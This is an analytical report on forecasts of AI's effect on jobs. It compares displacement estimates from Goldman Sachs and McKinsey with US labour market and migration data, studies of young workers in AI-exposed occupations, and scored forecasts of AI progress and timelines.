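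By the time Frey and Osborne reappraised their 2013 paper, language models could write essays and computer code. The pair asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon do, since they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and architects as low risk. In the 2013 paper, they had written that much of software engineers' work might soon be computerisable, but their classifier rated the occupation safe.

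They concluded that the old obstacles still mattered, especially for work that depends on meeting people in person. They also thought that language models might be close to their limit, which was a forecast about technology of the kind their original method had avoided. That forecast was wrong, as models have since advanced far beyond GPT-4, the best model they discussed.

### Exposure to language models and actual use

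Newer exposure scores usually measure how much AI could help with tasks instead of whether it could replace whole occupations. In 2023 Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, rated a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without loss of quality. They estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had found the greatest risk in low-paid ones. The same year, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could automate work equal to 300 million full-time jobs, according to the NZ Herald.

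In November 2025 McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 per cent of American working hours, a figure it called "not a forecast of job losses" (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). It based the estimate on the tasks in over 800 occupations and on surveys of experts. The McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* adds that adoption could take decades. Earlier McKinsey research measured the same work in two ways and found that about half of all paid activities in the world could be automated, but fewer than 5 per cent of occupations could be automated in full (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *What the future of work will mean for jobs, skills, and wages*).

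Records of how people use AI can replace some of the judgement in these estimates with data. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic matched conversations with its Claude models to the tasks in O*NET. In about 36 per cent of occupations, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, and in about 4 per cent for at least three-quarters. AI use has grown much since then. These records cover only one company's customers, and they can't show whether a conversation replaced paid work, improved it, or had nothing to do with a job.

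### The steps from exposure to a lost job

A task that a machine could do becomes a lost job only after several other things have happened.

Employers have to adopt the technology before it can replace jobs, and law, habit and customers' preferences can all delay adoption. Adoption also has to be profitable. Frey and Osborne cite evidence that in the eighteenth century only Britain at first mechanised cotton production, because British wages were unusually high compared with the price of machines. The employer must then reorganise the work so that the saved hours add up to whole jobs. If 20 people each save an hour a day, the employer still needs all 20 until it redistributes their work.

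When automation makes a product cheaper, people may buy more of it, and the firm that makes it may need as many workers as before. New work may also appear, in the same occupation or elsewhere. Spreadsheets ended much of the manual calculation that accounting clerks did, but accountants moved on to other tasks.

A simple formula shows how much these steps matter:

jobs afterwards = jobs before × (1 − E × A × S) × (1 + g)

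E is the share of working hours exposed to AI, A is the share of those hours in which employers adopt it, S is the share of time AI saves in the hours where it is adopted, after subtracting the time people spend checking its results, and g is the growth in the output customers want. Cost affects A. Under the formula, saved time becomes fewer jobs, but whether this happens depends on how employers reorganise work. Suppose E and S are both 50 per cent.

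| Adoption (A) | Growth in output (g) | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | +0.8% |
| 40% | 5% | −5.5% |
| 80% | 12% | −10.4% |
| 80% | 5% | −16.0% |

Exposure is 50 per cent in every row, so the range comes entirely from differences in adoption and demand, and more accurate exposure scores would not narrow it.

### Goldman Sachs: up to 9 per cent of workers

In October 2026 Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3 per cent. He assumed that AI would eventually raise productivity in rich countries by 15 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

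In August 2025 Briggs and a colleague had made the same productivity assumption and estimated 6 to 7 per cent, within a range of 3 to 14. The new figure is well inside that range, so the rise of more than a third is weaker evidence about AI than about how loosely productivity determines displacement. The productivity assumption is also disputed. In November 2026 Frey argued that new technology, including AI, does not necessarily raise productivity (Partridge (2026), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*).

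Briggs had earlier described the 9 per cent as 15 million workers over a decade, or a gross flow of about 125,000 a month. American employers already lay off about 1.6 million people a month. If the displacement were spread evenly over the decade, it would be hard to see in the totals, but Briggs doesn't expect an even spread. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and held steady while the economy grew. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for every percentage point rise in national unemployment. If a recession raised unemployment by three points, the extra fall in such an occupation would be about 12 per cent.

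This part of the estimate rests on decades of data, though the effects of machines that took over routine work may be a poor guide to the effects of AI that can write reports. It also makes the estimate hard to refute while the economy is growing, because Briggs would not expect layoffs then. Goldman's economists do not forecast a recession in 2027, and they expect displacement to have a larger effect only in later years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

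### McKinsey: 6 to 16 million people changing occupation

McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by 2035 automation could remove demand for work equal to 36 million American jobs, while growth elsewhere adds demand for more than 40 million. Much of the change would happen within occupations, as people take on different tasks. About 11 million workers, or 7 per cent, might have to change occupation. This estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour.

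The researchers call these figures "model outputs", not measurements. The range shows how the results vary when some assumptions change, so it isn't a prediction interval. In 2023 McKinsey expected at least 12 million Americans to need a new occupation by the end of 2030, according to Fortune's *Women will be more likely to be forced to switch occupations* (2023). The later projection's total is slightly smaller, but it covers a different period, which ends five years later.

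| Step | Goldman Sachs | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Assumption: wide enough to raise productivity by 15% | Assumption: varied to give the range |
| Cost | Assumption: contained in the 15% | Assumption: contained in the pace of adoption |
| Reorganisation | Data on past technologies, assumed to apply to AI | Task data and expert judgement, combined in a model |
| Demand | Partly data, on unemployment after past productivity gains | Data on ageing, with assumptions about incomes and investment |
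| New work | Not subtracted from the 9% | Assumption: includes jobs that nobody can yet imagine |

McKinsey's range of roughly 4 to 10 per cent of workers and Goldman's 9 per cent seem to agree, but one counts workers who are displaced and the other counts workers who change occupation. A bookkeeper who loses one job and finds another as a bookkeeper has been displaced without changing occupation, while a cashier who leaves a shrinking shop to train as a nurse has changed occupation, perhaps without being laid off. Ramírez and colleagues think only about one in seven of the workers who must move to a new job could do so with little or no retraining.

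Neither estimate will be easy to check. "Up to 9 per cent" is compatible with any smaller number, as was the forecast of "as many as 50 million" environmental refugees, and it applies only if productivity rises by 15 per cent. McKinsey's projection has a date and a lower limit, but millions of Americans change occupation for ordinary reasons, and a count in 2035 would have to separate them from people displaced by automation.

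## The 2025 warning of mass white-collar unemployment and the American job market since

Goldman Sachs and McKinsey look about a decade ahead. Lichtenberg recounts that in May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent, both within one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. In November 2026 American unemployment was 4.0 per cent.

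Nobody will be able to score the warning strictly, even in 2030, because "could" doesn't specify a probability. But the warning includes two quantities and a period, so it is possible to work out how fast the job market would have to change. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November. In a labour force of the same size, a rate of 10 per cent would mean about 17 million unemployed, and 20 per cent about 35 million. To reach even the lower figure by May 2030, the number would have to rise by almost 250,000 a month, whereas over the past year it fell by about 75,000 a month.

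The warning's two figures also don't fit together well. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US count about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If a third of those are entry-level, losing half of that third would raise unemployment to about 7 per cent, assuming nobody who lost a job found other work. Unemployment of 10 per cent would require losing about a third of all white-collar jobs with nothing to replace them, and 20 per cent would require losing almost nine in ten. These shares would be lower under a broader definition of white-collar work, and people who lose their jobs also spend less, which leads to further job losses. Even so, the unemployment figure is a much bolder claim than the one about entry-level jobs.

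Amodei has since described how jobs might survive. In May 2026 Fortune reported that he had cited the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, Amodei said, "everyone does the 10% of the job". The earlier formula for jobs after automation implies that employment would then hold steady only if people wanted ten times as much output. Demand may grow that much for software, but it is hard to imagine for payroll processing.

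### Low unemployment and weak hiring

According to Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, the unemployment rate and the number of people out of work both fell over the year from their November 2025 levels of 4.5 per cent and 7.8 million. Few people are losing their jobs. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in the four weeks to 7 November, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest level on record. In September employers laid off 1 per cent of their workers.

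Other figures are weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). They made 5.4 million hires in September, or 3.4 per cent of employment. Average hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent in the year to November, the slowest pace since May 2021, while inflation was near 4 per cent. This suggests that employers were not competing hard for workers, even though unemployment was low.

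Benefit claims measure firing well but hiring poorly, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim. Figures on how long people have been out of work can also mislead. In November half of the unemployed had been looking for more than 12.2 weeks, the longest median in five years, and 28 per cent had been looking for at least 27 weeks. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026), the labour economist Guy Berger explains that both figures rose because the number of short-term unemployed fell, while the number of people out of work for 15 weeks or more hardly changed. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) likewise reports a stable rate of long-term unemployment since August 2025, so the long-term unemployed have become a larger share of a smaller number of unemployed people.

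### How many new jobs keep unemployment steady

A cut of 6,000 jobs alongside falling unemployment looks contradictory, but the number of jobs an economy needs depends on how fast its adult population grows. Economists call the number that keeps unemployment steady the break-even rate:

new jobs needed = growth in adult population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

The participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work. If it is 62 per cent and 96 per cent of those people have jobs, then:

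200,000 more adults a month: 200,000 × 0.62 × 0.96 ≈ 119,000 jobs

30,000 more adults a month: 30,000 × 0.62 × 0.96 ≈ 18,000 jobs

The table applies the formula to three rates of population growth, starting from November's 4.0 per cent unemployment. Employers add 18,000 jobs a month in every row.

| Change in adult population a month | Jobs needed a month | Unemployment after a year |
|---|---|---|
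| +200,000 | 119,000 | 4.7% |
| +30,000 | 18,000 | 4.0% |
| −30,000 | −18,000 | 3.8% |

Employers want the same number of extra workers in each row, yet unemployment rises, stays level or falls. Unemployment can therefore be low even when demand for workers is weak. The first row probably exaggerates the difference, because newcomers also spend money and so create jobs. Even without correcting for that, slower population growth holds the unemployment rate down by only about 0.7 percentage points a year. That could mask a mild slump, but not a rise to 10 per cent.

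In *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, economists at the Federal Reserve banks of Dallas and San Francisco, used immigration court records to estimate the break-even rate. By their estimate, it peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 and was slightly below zero from August to December 2025.

Part of that fall reflects lower participation. When the team held participation constant, the break-even rate fell from 160,000 in 2023 to about 30,000 by the end of 2025. The choice between the two versions matters a lot for judging AI's effects. The break-even rate falls when people retire, because the economy then needs fewer jobs, but it also falls when people stop looking for work because nobody will hire them, which is the problem an observer is trying to detect. Cheremukhin and colleagues say the two causes are difficult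 to separate in real time.

Official figures seem to show that the labour force shrank by a million over the past year, but statisticians adopt new population estimates each January without correcting earlier months. Berger cites an experimental series that does correct them, which shows growth of 337,000, down from more than a million the year before. Keeping unemployment at 4 per cent with that growth requires about 27,000 new jobs a month, close to the constant-participation estimate. Employers added an average of 58,000 a month over the past six months, so unemployment should have edged down, as it did. Berger also cites the share of people of prime working age who have a job, which was 80.7 per cent in November, unchanged from October. That measure doesn't depend on who is looking for work and shows no sign of a collapse in demand, though it leaves out most workers in their early twenties.

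### Immigration forecasts since 2023

Interpreting the monthly job figures now requires a good estimate of migration, and forecasts of migration have been both too high and too low. In early 2024 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes non-partisan projections for Congress, concluded that the population had grown much faster since 2020 than it had estimated, mainly because of a surge in migration that it had not anticipated. The Census Bureau raised its estimates only in December 2024, according to Brookings' *Higher new Census population estimates will affect the employment report*. An economist who relied on the old population figures in 2023 would have set the break-even rate too low and mistaken ordinary job growth for a boom.

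The next errors were in the opposite direction. The table compares net migration projections from the CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) with estimates by Wendy Edelberg, Stan Veuger and Tara Watson, economists at two Washington research institutes.

| Source and date | Net migration in 2025 | Net migration in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, January 2025 | 2.0 million | 1.6 million |
| CBO, January 2026 | 410,000 | 570,000 |
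| Edelberg and colleagues, December 2026 | −260,000 to −70,000 | −890,000 to −340,000 |

The midpoint of the latest range for 2026 is −615,000, which is 2.2 million below the CBO's January 2025 projection. A percentage error would be meaningless because the outcome is negative.

The CBO aims for the middle of the likely range of outcomes if laws and policies don't change. They did change, so its figures resemble Dustmann's forecast, which depended on a condition that failed in 2004. The CBO attributes most of its revision to administrative actions taken since President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. A new law had a smaller effect, and the CBO expected it to lead to 290,000 removals between 2026 and 2029, according to Axios' *Without immigration, U.S. population could start to decline as soon as 2031* (2025).

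Most of the change came from a drop in arrivals. *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (Gooding, 2026) reports that arrivals fell from around 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025. Deportations had a much smaller effect, though they get more attention.

Estimates of past years also keep changing, so policy doesn't explain every revision. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the CBO lowered its estimate of net migration in 2024 by 500,000 and raised the one for 2023 by 140,000. In January 2026, Edelberg and colleagues still thought net migration in 2026 might be positive, as Brown (2026) notes in *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time*. Their December midpoint implies that the U.S. population will shrink by about 115,000 in 2026. The CBO had not expected growth to stop until 2056.

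These revisions are large enough to change how a jobs report should be interpreted. The CBO's January 2026 projection and the December midpoint differ by about 1.2 million people a year, or 100,000 a month. If all of those people were adults with average labor force participation, the break-even rate of job growth would differ by about 59,000 jobs a month, roughly as many as employers have been adding.

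Forecasts for 2027 show the same problem. J.P. Morgan expects employers to add at least 137,000 jobs a month, the Philadelphia Fed's panel of forecasters expects 62,800, and the CBO expects 31,000. Their unemployment forecasts are much closer together, at 4.1, 4.3 and 4.5 per cent. None expects unemployment near the level in Amodei's warning.

### What has happened in exposed occupations

National totals are too broad to show whether AI is replacing particular workers, so researchers compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tracked how people moved into and out of unemployment. He found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. Unemployed workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new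 jobs, but employed workers were not losing theirs any faster.

A standard formula shows why slower job finding is enough to raise unemployment:

unemployment rate ≈ s / (s + f)

Here s is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs and become unemployed each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find work. If s is 1 per cent and f is 25 per cent, unemployment settles at 3.8 per cent. If f drops to 20 per cent, the average search lengthens from four months to five, and unemployment rises to 4.8 per cent with no increase in layoffs.

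*Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), by Katarína Borovičková and Claudia Macaluso of the Richmond Fed, examines how much of the national slowdown AI could explain. They sorted people by how firmly attached they were to the labour force and by their occupation's exposure to AI, then measured how much each group contributed to the fall in the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. The rate fell most for strongly attached workers in exposed occupations, but few of the unemployed are in this group, so it accounted for at most about a third of the total decline. Workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half.

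Borovičková and Macaluso think AI caused the recent gap between exposed and less exposed workers with strong attachment. They note that a similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s and connect it with the spread of personal computers. The dot-com crash happened in the same years, so the gap might instead reflect a slump in office and technology work.

The most detailed evidence on young people comes from ADP, a company that processes payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations in five equal groups by exposure to language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The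 study's headline figure compares the two:

1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 19%

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample.

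The shortfall on this measure has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave 13 and 16 per cent, but those figures came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so comparing 13 with 19 would overstate the deterioration.

Other researchers find similar signs. *You're (not) Hired*, a study of Census Bureau workforce data, reports lower employment and fewer hires of young workers in AI-exposed industries across most sectors. Its event studies suggest that hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The speed raises some doubt that AI was the cause, since few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026), Smith, of the Dallas Fed, concludes that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

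The Burning Glass report covers white-collar workers of all ages. White-collar employment is about 1.5 million below where it would be if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. About 700,000 of those jobs have disappeared since April 2023, and employers never created the other 800,000 or so. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

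### Studies that find no effect

The Yale Budget Lab, a university research centre, found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. In its analysis of 14 October 2026, it also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the group that most people expected to suffer first. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when AI use at work might have been common enough to matter. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job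 but weren't officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do from home. This fits a New York Fed study that attributed most of the rise in unemployment among recent graduates to remote work, because firms are reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person (AP's *Young and unemployed?* (2026)). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they account for remote work.

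### Why the results differ

Some of these findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones, and five would-be programmers become electricians. The groups now number 95 and 105. The payroll study's method would put employment in exposed occupations 9.5 per cent below where it should be, but a survey would show no rise in unemployment because everyone still has a job. Each person who moved counts twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other. If much of the 19 per cent comes from such moves, AI is affecting which jobs young people get more than whether they get one.

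The comparison group raises a further difficulty. Edelberg and colleagues' work on migration suggests one reason less exposed occupations might be growing. Brown reports staff shortages in construction and elder care, which rely on immigrants and involve relatively little work that a language model can do. If employers there are hiring more young Americans because fewer immigrants are coming, the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations would widen even if AI had no effect. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to consider migration when interpreting that gap as well as the national unemployment rate.

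November 2022 is a natural baseline because ChatGPT appeared that month, but it also came near the end of a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before then, especially around the pandemic. They reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below normal. That is a fair reply, but occupations that had returned to normal after several turbulent years would not necessarily have stayed there.

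The Burning Glass figure depends even more on its baseline, which extends a trend about seven years beyond the data. If the baseline assumed that white-collar employment would grow 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the old trend, the expected total would be about 700,000 lower and the estimated shortfall would shrink by almost half. Slower growth in the working population could easily reduce employment growth by that much.

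A study's result can reverse depending on when its data end. EIG (2025), a study by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, and rose faster among the least exposed fifth. Kaymak's study, whose data end later, finds the opposite. The two studies also measure exposure differently, so the later date may not fully explain the difference, but it is what one would expect if the effect had appeared only recently.

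Brynjolfsson and colleagues have millions of payroll records, but mostly from larger firms, and their main sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. The gap is smaller in national household surveys, which represent the country better. But these surveys include few people aged 22 to 25 in any one kind of work, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a moderate effect.

The gap in the payroll data also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the education that each occupation requires. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as a fall in demand for office work, the adjustment correctly removes a part of the gap that AI didn't cause. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes some of AI's real effect.

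The evidence that employers have cut entry-level hiring in exposed occupations is fairly good, since payroll records, government data and job-search figures all show it. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused.

### Delay, slow adoption or an early sign

In October 2025 the Goldman Sachs economists David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei predicted that AI's full effect on jobs might not become apparent until a recession. The bank expects the present "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last through 2027. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank already sees some damage. People who lose jobs in exposed occupations take about five weeks longer to find work, and those aged 35 and over fare worst. Goldman's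 view gives little support to Amodei's warning. If the economy avoids a recession until May 2030, most of the losses should come too late to fit his timeline. Goldman also estimates that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers, but over a decade in which many of them would find other jobs.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that changes work only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it. Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which AI shrinks the filling, the core tasks, while the bread around it grows because somebody has to check and supervise the results. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. Berger's *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* offers some support. He thinks the average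 effect so far is very small, and notes that software developers' share of American employment rose over the past year, although AI has changed their work more than most.

AI adoption looks fast by at least one measure. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the Texas firms the Dallas Fed surveyed in May 2026 said they used AI, up from 40 per cent two years earlier. But a firm can answer yes if one department uses a chatbot to draft emails, so the figure is compatible with firms reorganising work slowly, which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on.

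Weak hiring of young people could still be the beginning of something larger. Employers usually find it easier to leave vacancies unfilled than to dismiss staff. If 18 per cent of a firm's junior staff leave or are promoted each year and the firm replaces none of them, half of those jobs will be gone in three and a half years, about the time left before May 2030, without the firm laying anyone off. Record-low benefit claims are therefore good evidence against Amodei's unemployment figure but weak evidence against his claim about entry-level jobs.

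Hiring has not fallen nearly that far. If the shortfall in the payroll data kept widening at the past year's pace, it would reach about 36 per cent by May 2030. Part of that would come from growth in other occupations rather than job losses in exposed ones, and this report's earlier cases give little reason to trust a straight-line projection over four years. A larger change should also spread, first to people in their late twenties and then from hiring to layoffs. Up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found much smaller differences between exposed and less exposed occupations in every age group above 25.

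## Forecasts of AI's pace and of the social upheaval it may cause

Whether weak hiring of young people turns into a larger social disruption depends on how fast AI improves and on how employers, voters and governments react. A forecaster therefore has to predict both what AI will be able to do by a given date and how people, firms and governments will respond, and can be right about one but wrong about the other.

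It is easy to confuse forecasts of AI's pace with forecasts of the social upheaval it may cause. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's organisers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. One question was about every task and the other about every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is probably due to wording.

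### Eighteen months of AI forecasts, scored

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked a year and a half of forecasts of AI progress, including his own. He found that nearly everyone had expected too little (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Even *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues 2025), a scenario of unusually fast progress, underestimated how much money AI companies would make.

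The table shows some of Todd's comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The time horizon, a measure from the non-profit evaluator METR, is how long people take to do tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
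| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
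| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the advances they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

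Todd traces part of his own error to the way he extended trends. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so equal steps in ability produce small gains at first and large ones later. Suppose that ability, x, rises by one unit every six months and that the score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

As x rises from −3 to 0 in steps of 1, the score rises from 5 per cent to 12, 27 and then 50. A forecaster who saw the first 7-point gain and expected the same gain at each later step would predict 19 and 26 instead of 27 and 50. Todd's other mistake was to assume that the speed-up beginning in 2024 would partly fade. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

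The record is less one-sided than Todd's table suggests. Todd expected leading AI companies to earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, against an outcome of 40.7. The median was also about right for a test of AI research skills, but it was 13 points too low for simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for a hacking test. Although forecasters still tended to underestimate progress, they did fairly well when looking only a year ahead. The seven misses in Todd's table are also much weaker evidence than seven independent misses would be, because one burst of progress can raise several scores and AI companies' revenue together.

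The record also doesn't show clearly whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The questions had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on three earlier benchmarks.

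Forecasts of how the economy would respond to AI did better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. This is a modest success, since predicting little change soon is usually safe and the effects may only be late. Still, the company leaders' good record on AI's abilities doesn't extend to their warnings about jobs, which depend on the economy's response. The cautious forecasters have so far been right about that response.

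### The forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

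Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress 1.7 times, which agrees with a simple calculation:

speed-up due to AI = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. For that range, the same calculation gives a speed-up due to AI of between 1.2 and 2.4 times, so the evidence is compatible with either a modest or a dramatic effect.

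The estimate is also evidence against the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the probability of a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent. Either something unlikely happened, or METR's estimate is too high, or the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly accept the last explanation but could not find out why the model was wrong. One of their new forecasts nevertheless keeps the model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's figure. The runs that remain are extreme ones from a model that they think failed, and the median arrival date in those runs is February 2027.

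Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is only limited support for the dates, because they rely heavily on recent reports of how much AI helps research, some from Anthropic itself. If those reports are exaggerated, several of the dates are too early.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts before. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were later. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives quickly, but it means critics need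 to score each dated version, because the latest one will always look better informed.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees around a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

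The outcome will not settle their disagreement. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50 per cent against Erdil's 20 and the event happens, the evidence favours Kokotajlo by 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours Erdil by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1. Erdil's shorter-term predictions are more useful for checking his judgement. By next year he expects robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam.

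### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed survey of how the economy may respond to AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public gave forecasts for the United States. Participants took eight hours on average.

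They considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the moderate one, AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and helps run research laboratories. In the rapid one, AI outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a very competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory work. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 and the rapid one 14. Participants then forecast economic outcomes both for the future they expected and for one in which the rapid scenario came true.

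| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth a year, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Economic growth a year, 2050, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| The same, if rapid | 59% | 60% | 59% | 61% |
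| Labour force participation, 2050, if rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

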